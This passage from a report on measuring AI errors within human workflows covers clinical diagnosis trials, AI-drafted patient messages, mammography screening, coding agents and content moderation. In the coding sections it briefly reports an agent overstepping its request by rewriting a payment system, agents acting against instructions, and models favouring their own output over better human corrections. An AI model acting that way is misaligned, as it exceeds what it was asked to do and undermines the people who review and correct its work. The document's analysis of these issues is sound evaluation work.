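| X-rays without patient history, second study design | 1,980 | +0.56 (0.26) | −1.75 (0.55) |
| X-rays plus patient history, second study design | 1,977 | +0.24 (0.31) | −1.43 (0.63) |
| X-rays without patient history, third study design | 875 | +1.85 (0.73) | −2.46 (0.91) |
| X-rays plus patient history, third study design | 875 | +1.06 (0.76) | −1.57 (0.73) |
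| Melanoma, plain AI support | 1,508 | +8.36 (1.07) | −2.06 (1.08) |
| Melanoma, AI support plus explanations | 1,508 | +7.13 (1.07) | −3.28 (1.08) |

Four of the six gains over unaided clinicians are statistically clear, meaning that a one-sided 95% confidence bound lies above zero. The exceptions are the two X-ray settings in which clinicians had the patient's history. By the same standard, assisted clinicians did worse than the model in all six settings, although the gap for melanoma with plain AI support only just qualifies, at 1.9 standard errors.

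How much the AI helped varied a lot by setting. Plain AI support closed about 80% of the gap between the unaided clinician and the model in the melanoma study, and between 14% and 43% of it in the X-ray settings.

The scores reward accurate probabilities as well as correct diagnoses. A clinician who says 95% when 80% would be more accurate loses points, even if both figures lead to the same treatment. Overconfidence may therefore explain some of the clinicians' deficit, and the scores can't be converted into the error rates e and W. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once and may have remembered it.

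A trial with right-or-wrong answers found the same order. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave written kidney cases to 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them nephrologists, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. Clinicians without AI were correct 37.2% of the time, clinicians who saw GPT-5's suggestions 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

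Clinicians in the AI group answered once before seeing GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. They corrected 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. Those 93 count towards the introduced error rate, h, even though the clinicians were wrong before they saw the suggestion. GPT-5 may also have been right in some or all of the 69 cases that clinicians got right at first, so it made between 178 and 247 correct suggestions. Dividing 93 by these totals gives an h between 38% and 52%.

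Only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5, a much lower rate than among the nurses or the heart-sound listeners. But the 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the group, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the rate when GPT-5 was wrong could be higher.

The trial also shows why an evaluator needs a separate group without AI. Although participants were randomly assigned, the AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group that never had AI. Perhaps people put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. Comparing first and final answers within the AI group gives a gain of 32 percentage points, while comparing the AI group's final answers with the other group's answers gives 20.

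In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 61 readers from 17 countries each assessed 60 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Their AUC was 0.882 without AI and 0.916 with it. The AI alone reached 0.947, so assistance closed about half the gap between the unassisted readers and the AI. Less experienced readers gained 0.053 and experts 0.018.

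In a third of the assessments, a reader gave the same patient a different score with AI than without it. These changes can't all be attributed to the AI, because radiologists also change their minds when they reread a scan after a month. Measuring the AI's share would require a second reading without AI.

The size of the gap seems to depend on how people and the model work together. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% and 85% in two collaborative arrangements with AI, while the AI alone scored 90%. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to a language model did not score significantly differently from those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. An organisation that tested only those two groups of physicians might have concluded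 that the model was no use for diagnosis.

### What reader studies leave out

All of these studies used cases that somebody had already prepared. The kidney cases were tidy accounts built around a single diagnosis, and Twilt and colleagues excluded scans with severe imaging artefacts and men who had already had prostate treatment. A real record may contain contradictory notes and more than one illness, and somebody has to decide which parts of it to give the model. Bentegeac and colleagues say that results from such prepared cases cannot settle whether AI should replace clinicians.

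Clinicians in practice can also get information that isn't in the file by examining the patient, asking another question, phoning a colleague or ordering a test, and any of these might expose an error in the model's answer. The X-ray results fit this idea, because the model's lead over assisted clinicians was smaller in both designs when clinicians had the patient's history, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

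A reader's mistake in a study also harms nobody. Real responsibility might make clinicians more careful, or more reluctant to overrule a machine if they would have to defend doing so later. Interruptions and long patient lists would probably make them less accurate. It is hard to say which effect would be largest, so the model's lead on prepared cases may not be a good estimate of its lead in a hospital.

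A systematic review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which Bentegeac and colleagues also cite, suggests that the lead shrinks. Models beat humans in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when tasks were more realistic and clinicians more experienced. But many of the studies tested models much weaker than GPT-5, so the review may understate what current models can do.

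### Replies to patients

In American health systems, patients write to their clinicians through online portals, and AI now drafts some of the replies. Biro and colleagues, whose experiment compared omissions with other errors, also measured how many faulty drafts physicians would send. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, of which four contained serious errors:

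- a mistake in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Only one physician fixed all four faulty drafts, yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts.

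These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without catching its error. For each error, at least 13 physicians missed it and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A log that counted those drafts as corrected would overstate how often physicians catch errors.

With only four errors, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. All 20 physicians also worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves.

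Clinicians in live pilots relied on the drafts far less. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, cover 23 studies, including pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found low adoption and a near-universal need for edits before sending.

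In one pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians kept the pleasantries in the AI drafts but rewrote much of the substance. They spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. In another pilot, clinicians reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load, although the time they spent on messages did not change.

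Physicians sent drafts unedited much more often in the experiment than in the pilots, partly because Biro and colleagues asked them to review each draft. Clinicians in the pilots could ignore the draft and start from a blank page. The planted errors were also in otherwise usable replies, whereas many real drafts were probably unhelpful in obvious ways, such as recommending an appointment when the patient wanted an answer.

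Low use is only partly reassuring, because clinicians choose which drafts to use and will tend to choose those that look right. A calmly worded draft that attributes ketoacidosis to a stomach bug could easily be among them. In the pilot with 12% use, clinicians still used about 2,600 of the 21,323 drafts, and the usage rate does not show how many of those contained unnoticed errors.

Clinicians may also ignore a good draft because it is quicker to phone the patient or write "yes, that's fine". Draft use also depends on who the operators are. In the pilot with 17.5% use, the rate rose to 35.8% in a follow-up period when nurses had joined the physicians. It hardly changed when developers improved the prompt, even though clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down.

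Hu and colleagues describe two studies in which clinicians judged the drafts themselves, with very different results. In Small and colleagues' study, 16 primary care physicians rated drafts from a silent trial and clinicians' real replies about equal in information quality. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiation oncologists assessed drafts for 100 invented patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Cancer patients' questions may be harder to answer, and mistakes may be more dangerous.

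A human editing a model's draft can produce a better answer than either would alone. In a small study by Tailor and colleagues, retina specialists answered 21 typical patient questions with and without GPT-4's help. Other specialists rated the answers that experts wrote with GPT-4 highest for overall quality, ahead of answers by experts alone and by any of the chatbots alone. An expert can add facts and judgement to a draft that is already clear and polite. But a diagnosis often has one right answer, and when the model's diagnosis is correct, a clinician who overrules it can only make the result worse.

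### Patients who consult a chatbot themselves

The gap between model and workflow is largest when the operator is a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess as if they had happened at home. Each person had to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

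When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The transcripts show where the correct answers were lost:

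| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies during the conversation | 66% to 73% |
| User's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from people giving the chatbot incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

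The second loss occurred when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct. People were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

The 94.9% depends on a description that doctors wrote. A hospital could in principle let a model read X-rays with no radiologist, but a chatbot can't learn a patient's symptoms unless the patient describes them. For someone deciding whether to offer such a service, the useful comparison is therefore with the control group. The 94.9% still suggests that better questions and clearer answers could help much more than additional medical knowledge.

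The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. They also ran the experiment with simulated patients in place of the participants, and these named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores, so a developer could not have used them to find the scenarios in which people would struggle.

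### What a large screening trial can establish

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI is much stronger evidence about a workflow than any reader study, because it involved real screening and followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

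Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (P = .031). The rest were *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This is good evidence that the combined workflow can replace double reading in a programme like Sweden's. It is less certain to work as well elsewhere, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

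The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, which surface after a clear screening, and the control group had 93, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers found at screening might otherwise have stayed unnoticed for more than two years. Finding them sooner may save lives, though some might never have caused harm. The trial's researchers plan to study the next round of screening, which should help to settle this.

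The 80.5% is the sensitivity of the software and radiologists together, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial's main results don't show how many cancers radiologists found despite a low score, or how many suspicious areas they wrongly dismissed. The software may have raised the figure by directing a second reader to the riskiest scans, marking areas that people would have overlooked, or making radiologists more alert when the score was high.

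In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the Swedish trial's version of the software alone on 117,709 old screening examinations. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rules, a single reader would have examined the other 12.9% of the radiologists' cancers, so detecting them would have depended on that person alone.

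These percentages can't be compared with the trial's 80.5% sensitivity, because a top score is not a decision to recall a woman for further tests. The software gave a top score to 10.1% of examinations, whereas radiologists had recalled only about 3% of the women, so treating every top score as a recall would have roughly tripled the number of recalls. A top score also doesn't prove that the software marked the right spot. The screen-detected cancers are by definition ones that radiologists could find without AI, so the 200 interval cancers are the better test of whether the software detects cancers that radiologists miss.

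Larsen and colleagues also tested a newer version, which became available for clinical use in December 2024. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers but to almost the same share of interval cancers as before (44.5%). It dropped 24 interval cancers from the top score and raised 23 others to it. A programme that installs the newer version would be using a different model from the one in the trial, and some women's mammograms would get one reader instead of two as a result.

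British researchers have tested a different system, Google's, without human help. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a retrospective study of 115,973 mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%. When the researchers ran the AI silently at 12 screening sites, the live cases differed so much from the old ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging a case.

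People can both improve and worsen such a system's output. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, researchers replaced the second of two human readers with AI for 50,000 women from two British centres, and 22 readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, which improved specificity, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, because the signs may have been too faint to justify a recall at the time. After arbitration, the workflow was about as accurate as two human readers.

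Similar software can also produce different results because programmes use it differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The reviewers think that whether recalls rise or fall depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it resolves disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

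The Swedish team is trying to separate the software's contribution from the radiologists'. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the software on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists had read without it. The team can then compare radiologists' performance with and without AI on mammograms with similar scores. If the software mainly helps radiologists notice cancers, they should miss fewer cancers on high-scoring mammograms when they have it. The team is also re-examining the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original images.

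## Software written with coding agents

Software projects keep better records than most clinics do, because version control tools store every version of the code that someone chooses to save, along with that person's name. But people often correct an agent's code before saving it, so these records can omit the corrections, just as a signed clinical note can.

A *coding agent* is a model that can read and edit a project's files, run its tests and revise its own work. Programmers save changes in *commits*, each with an author's name and a short description. Someone who wants to add commits to a shared project opens a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers *merge* it into the main code or close it.

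### One change, from prompt to merged code

Suppose a gym wants its software to show how much each member owes. The request is only for a function that adds up the charges, so the engineer tells the agent that refunds reduce the balance and cancelled charges don't count. The agent starts rewriting the payment system as well, and she stops it. Its finished function crashes for members with no charges. She corrects the faulty line herself, runs the tests and opens a pull request. A colleague asks for clearer variable names, the agent changes them, and a maintainer merges the result. Two months later, another engineer notices that the total is wrong for members who joined mid-month, and fixes it while working on something else.

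The project's history shows a pull request that passed its tests and needed only better names. Of the agent's three mistakes, two left no trace and the third appears in an apparently unrelated change. People can make such repairs at six points:

| When | What a person may repair | What the project's history shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Fills gaps in the request | Nothing, unless someone keeps the prompts |
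| While the agent works | Redirects it, or abandons a bad attempt and starts again | Only the attempt that survived |
| Before the first commit | Edits the agent's code by hand | One commit that mixes the agent's work with the person's |
| During review | Points out a fault, which the agent or a person then fixes | A comment and usually another commit, though many teams combine the commits when they merge |
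| At the merge | Settles conflicts with other people's changes | A final version, often with no explanation |
| After the merge | Fixes a fault that someone has found in use | A separate change that may not mention the first |

The first row describes a repair to the request rather than to the agent's work, so an evaluator should count it as new information, not a corrected error. The review stage is the best documented, but an evaluator who relies on it will mostly see the faults that remained after the engineer's own checks.

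Saving the prompts, and a copy of the agent's files each time it stops, would close most of these gaps. It would also let an evaluator replay the task and preserve signs that the agent had acted against its instructions, which an engineer might otherwise clean up.

### Tasks that need both a person and an agent

People sometimes contribute much more than small corrections. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) had 45 experienced programmers attempt coding tasks with and without an agent, and also tested five models on such tasks. Hidden tests determined whether a solution passed. The agents alone passed 0.67% of the time, the programmers alone 18.89%, and programmers working with an agent 31.11%. Unlike the clinical workflows that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, the combined workflow here beat both the programmers alone and the agents alone by a wide margin.

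The way Luo and colleagues built the tasks explains much of the difference. They started with basic programming problems and made them hard for agents by adding vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code, or industry-specific rules. They made the same problems hard for unaided people by adding repetitive work, unfamiliar methods, and scoring that penalised slowness. They then tested each task template on agents and kept it only if a widely used commercial model solved no more than one of 20 versions and each of several leading models solved no more than one of 10.

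The benchmark therefore included only tasks that agents almost always failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can do 800 of a company's 1,000 programming jobs without help. It would score near zero on a benchmark drawn entirely from the other 200, and a manager who applied that score to all 1,000 jobs would badly underestimate the agent.

CentaurEval's templates were also selected because 2025 agents failed them, and agents had been improving quickly. *SWE-bench* is a benchmark of real problems reported by users of open-source software, in which tests decide whether an agent has fixed each problem. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that agents can replace human reviewers, reports that early systems solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench tasks, while the best solved more than 70% of a curated subset by late 2025. Current agents may be able to solve some of CentaurEval's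 templates, which would then no longer meet its entry rule. Its pass rates are evidence about 2025 agents on tasks selected because those agents failed them.

The benchmark shows that people and agents together did better than either alone on some realistic tasks, though only 31.11% of the joint attempts succeeded. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents' errors people caught, because programmers can also prevent errors, for example by clarifying a requirement before the agent starts.

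CentaurEval also could not have shown much harm from human involvement, because the agents alone produced almost no correct outputs for people to spoil. When a company gives agents mostly routine work, however, most of their code may be right before anyone touches it, and each unnecessary rewrite could break it. An evaluator should measure the introduced error rate, h, on the company's routine tasks rather than assume that programmers will help there because they helped on CentaurEval.

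### Defects that pass the tests

People can help on routine work only if they notice when finished-looking code is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether they do by controlling what a coding agent produced. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed its tests for another, and code with a *silent defect* for the third. A silent defect passes the available tests but breaks one of the task's requirements.

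The participants' code had to pass the tests before they could hand in each task. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were only slightly less confident when they failed to fix the defect than when they fixed it.

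Few participants simply accepted the passing tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

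The last row includes one fix in each round that bypassed some of the earlier stages.

In one task, which resembled the gym's billing function, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Many participants chose checks that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but misread the output.

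A company's logs would show extra checking in 65 of these 71 tasks, which might look like careful review. Time spent was a better sign of a fix than activity was. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself, so the gap overstates the difference in checking. Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

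More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success, so an organisation's most frequent users of agents may not be its best reviewers of agents' code.

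The second round went better mainly because participants chose better checks and interpreted them correctly. They had already seen their first-round results, and one said afterwards that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain part of the improvement. Programmers at work rarely learn so quickly about the defects they miss, so the first-round rate may better reflect ordinary review.

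A visible failure may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with failing tests, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, programmers using a more reliable agent would see fewer of the failures that prompt them to look closely.

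The catch rate in this experiment can't be assumed to hold at a software company. The tasks were short, most participants were not advanced programmers, and at least one said that the low stakes had reduced their effort. Programmers who know their own project might do much better, but they might also do worse, because the agent in the experiment was wrong in two tasks out of three, and people usually find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Catch rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across individual tasks.

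The contrast between silent and visible defects should carry over better, since a failing test shows a programmer where to look. If participants had fixed every visible failure, their combined catch rate for both kinds of defect would have been about 70%, which would hide the 39% rate for silent defects.

### Why merged code is weak evidence

In all 43 unfixed tasks, a programmer was willing to submit the code. In a real project, many of these submissions could have become merged pull requests with passing tests. A merge is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, and even weaker evidence that the agent's original code was correct, since people may have repaired it first.

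Some faults are found after the code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and compared them with people's in the same projects. The odds of a later verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. For example, if 10% of people's pull requests needed a fix, that odds ratio would mean about 15% of the agents' did.

That gap in fixes may not match the gap in errors. The comparison counts only fixes, so it omits errors that nobody has noticed. Maintainers might also check agents' code more closely and find more of its errors, or they might give agents work that tends to need more fixes no matter who does it.

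Of the verified fixes to agents' merges, 69.6% came from the same agent as the merge, and on average agents wrote 87.4% of the commits in each fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* concludes that agents largely finish their own work. But someone else may have found the problem that the agent fixed. If a gym member complained about a wrong bill, an engineer might paste the complaint into a prompt and let the agent correct the function. The commit history would list the agent as the author of the repair, although the member had found the error and the engineer had acted on it.

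When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed fixes looked much like the others. The clearest difference within a project was that they had more commits. This is some evidence that heavily reworked pull requests are more likely to need fixes after merging, perhaps because difficult tasks lead to both. But the number of commits is a crude measure of rework. It misses everything an engineer corrected before the first commit, and ten commits might contain ten repairs or one large feature built in stages.

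Maintainers' decisions also depend on things other than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's history with a project and social connection to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

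A closed pull request is also a poor guide to the agent's errors. The reasons for rejection in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) include abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work and unwanted features. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents attempted fixes, and found that non-merging was associated with timing and workflow problems as well as with failed tests and incomplete fixes. According to research cited in *Merged, Not Measured*, 33% of rejections among 717 closed agent pull requests had no visible explanation.

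Rejections do carry some information. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that unmerged pull requests failed automated tests more often and tended to make larger, more invasive changes. Wang and Yang (2026) found that maintainers rejected AI-generated requests more often for incomplete work and inadequate testing. But the merge rate combines these cases with all the others.

Two companies can report the same merge rate even if their agents have very different error rates. Suppose that maintainers at each of two hypothetical companies merge 70 of an agent's 100 pull requests. At the first company, engineers had repaired 15 of the 70 before the first commit, another 5 contain defects that nobody has noticed, and 10 of the 30 closed requests were correct but unwanted. The agent's own code was right in 50 + 10 = 60 cases, so its error rate, e, is 40%. At the second company, engineers repaired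 nothing, 2 merged requests contain hidden defects, and 22 of the 30 closed requests were correct duplicates. The agent was right in 68 + 22 = 90 cases, so e is 10%.

Automated tests avoid some of these problems, but they check only what their writers thought to test. A maintainer may reject code that passes every test because it mixes two unrelated changes or does something the project doesn't want. Maintainers of the projects in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* often asked for small changes with a single purpose, a requirement that tests of the program's behaviour would not check.

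An evaluator can compare test results with maintainers' judgment by giving maintainers a set of agent-written changes, some of which passed the tests and some of which failed. The maintainers should not know the test results or who wrote the code. For each change, they say whether they would merge it as it stands and, if not, what they would correct first. Recording incorrect changes separately from unwanted ones prevents a project's priorities from counting as the agent's errors. The accepted code still needs some independent checking, because maintainers can miss silent defects too.

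*The End of Code Review* goes further, concluding from agents' progress that they can take over the inspection of code from people. The silent-defect experiment gives that view some support, since a replacement would not have to be perfect to beat a catch rate of 39%. But SWE-bench measures how well an agent fixes problems, while a reviewer has to find them. The relevant test would give agents and programmers the same mix of defective and correct code and compare their catch rates and false alarms. A reviewing agent that shares the writing agent's blind spots could do well on visible failures but add little on silent ones.

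### The labs' figures on human steering

Two of the companies that build coding agents have published figures on how much their own employees still steer them. Khosravi and Huo cite a December 2025 Anthropic survey in which employees reported using Claude models frequently but being able to fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but that humans remain involved. Decrypt (October 2026), in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", reports that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

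The two results measure different things, although Google's 88% with human involvement leaves 12% without it, which falls within Anthropic's range of 0% to 20%. Anthropic's figure is employees' own estimate of how much of their work they can hand over completely. Google's is a share of code changes, measured ten months later and with different models. An employee who delegates nearly all small changes but no long projects could appear highly automated by Google's measure and barely automated by Anthropic's.

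Decrypt reports that AI writes most of Google's code, and Google's figure is also compatible with that. Suppose 100 changes contain 100 lines each, and people write 10 lines in each of 88 changes. People are then involved in 88% of the changes but have written only 880 of the 10,000 lines, or 8.8%. The 10 lines in a given change might include the decision that made it work, or they might only be comments.

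Neither figure is a model error rate. An engineer may steer an agent because it is making a mistake, because the request was unclear or because she has changed her mind. Code written without steering may also be wrong, since the programmers in the silent-defect experiment left most of the silent defects uncorrected. To turn a steering rate into an error rate, a lab would have to take a random sample of steered changes, let the agent finish each one without help, and have someone check the results. Some of the unaided versions might be as good as the steered ones or better, which would show the lab how much of the steering it needed.

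### Grading models by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' tasks and grading the output by hand. An October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

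*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November round with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

These scores are shares of a grading scheme, so 82% does not mean that the model completed 82% of the tasks acceptably. The model's error rate on these tasks was 100% if "wrong" means falling short of the employee standard, but probably much lower if it means being useless as a first draft. An evaluator therefore has to choose the standard before calculating e and apply the same one to the finished work. Otherwise the workflow might seem to remove errors when the evaluator has only judged the finished work more leniently.

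Epoch AI's work is mostly research and communication, so the scores don't show how often a coding agent's changes would satisfy a software company. But the two leading models in November were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results and 17 points apart on its real tasks, so a company can't rely on benchmarks to choose between agents. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that asks an agent to choose between code the agent wrote and an engineer's correction should check for the same bias, because the agent might undo a good repair.

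## Content moderation

Moderators on a large platform see only a small share of posts, and the model selects much of that share. They can therefore correct its false alarms but rarely learn which violations it missed. In most of the clinical and coding workflows above, by contrast, an operator could see all of the model's output.

### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. Software compares new posts with material Facebook has already banned, and AI models estimate how likely each post is to break a rule. The system then leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also handle posts users have reported, and see the most severe and fastest-spreading cases first. People can appeal if Facebook removes their post or rejects their report about someone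 else's.

The amount of human work depends on which rule is being enforced. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, excluding adverts and sales listings, and automation carried out 81% of those removals. It carried out 99% of removals for spam but only 15% of those for bullying. An error rate for Facebook as a whole therefore combines workflows that involve almost no people with others that depend on them.

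### One million posts

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. The model flags 12,000 posts, and reviewers judge every flagged post correctly.

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 (reviewers remove them) | 6,000 (reviewers clear them) |
| Not flagged | 4,000 (stay up) | 984,000 |

Every removal is correct, so an evaluator who checks only removals will find nothing wrong. But only 50% of the posts the model flags break the rules (its *precision*), and it flags 60% of all violations (its *recall*). If the platform let the model remove every post it flagged without human review, half of the removals would be mistakes.

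The model is wrong about 10,000 posts (6,000 false alarms and 4,000 misses), so its error rate, e, is 1%. A model that flagged nothing would have the same error rate, so precision and recall are more informative when violations are rare. The reviewers caught every false alarm but never saw the misses, so their catch rate, c, is 60% even though they made no mistakes.

User reports will reveal some of the 4,000 missed violations, but members of a private group that trades banned material are unlikely to report it. Seeding errors in the review queue would not help, because it tests only how people handle the posts that reach them. To estimate the total, the evaluator has to draw a random sample from the 988,000 unflagged posts. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 20 violations, which scales up to roughly 4,000.

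With only 20 violations in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for total misses runs from about 2,400 to 6,100, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 50% to 71%. A sample of 20,000 would narrow the interval to about 3,200 to 5,000 misses.

### Why reviewers make a doubtful answer key

Small labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are so rare. Suppose the people labelling the 5,000 sampled posts recognise all 20 violations but also wrongly flag 1% of the other 4,980. They will report about 70 violations. The evaluator will then estimate 13,800 misses instead of 4,000, and a recall of 30% instead of 60%. Having a second person judge those 70 posts, without knowing why they were chosen, would remove most of the false positives.

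Decisions from the ordinary review queue are an unreliable standard for scoring a model. A reviewer who sees that the model has labelled a post "hate speech" may agree partly because of the label, so the model's score can rise even when the label is wrong. Reviewers with a target number of posts per hour may not watch a video to the end or look up unfamiliar slang. They also disagree about what the rules mean. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 82% of posts, and a perfect model would score 90% against either of them.

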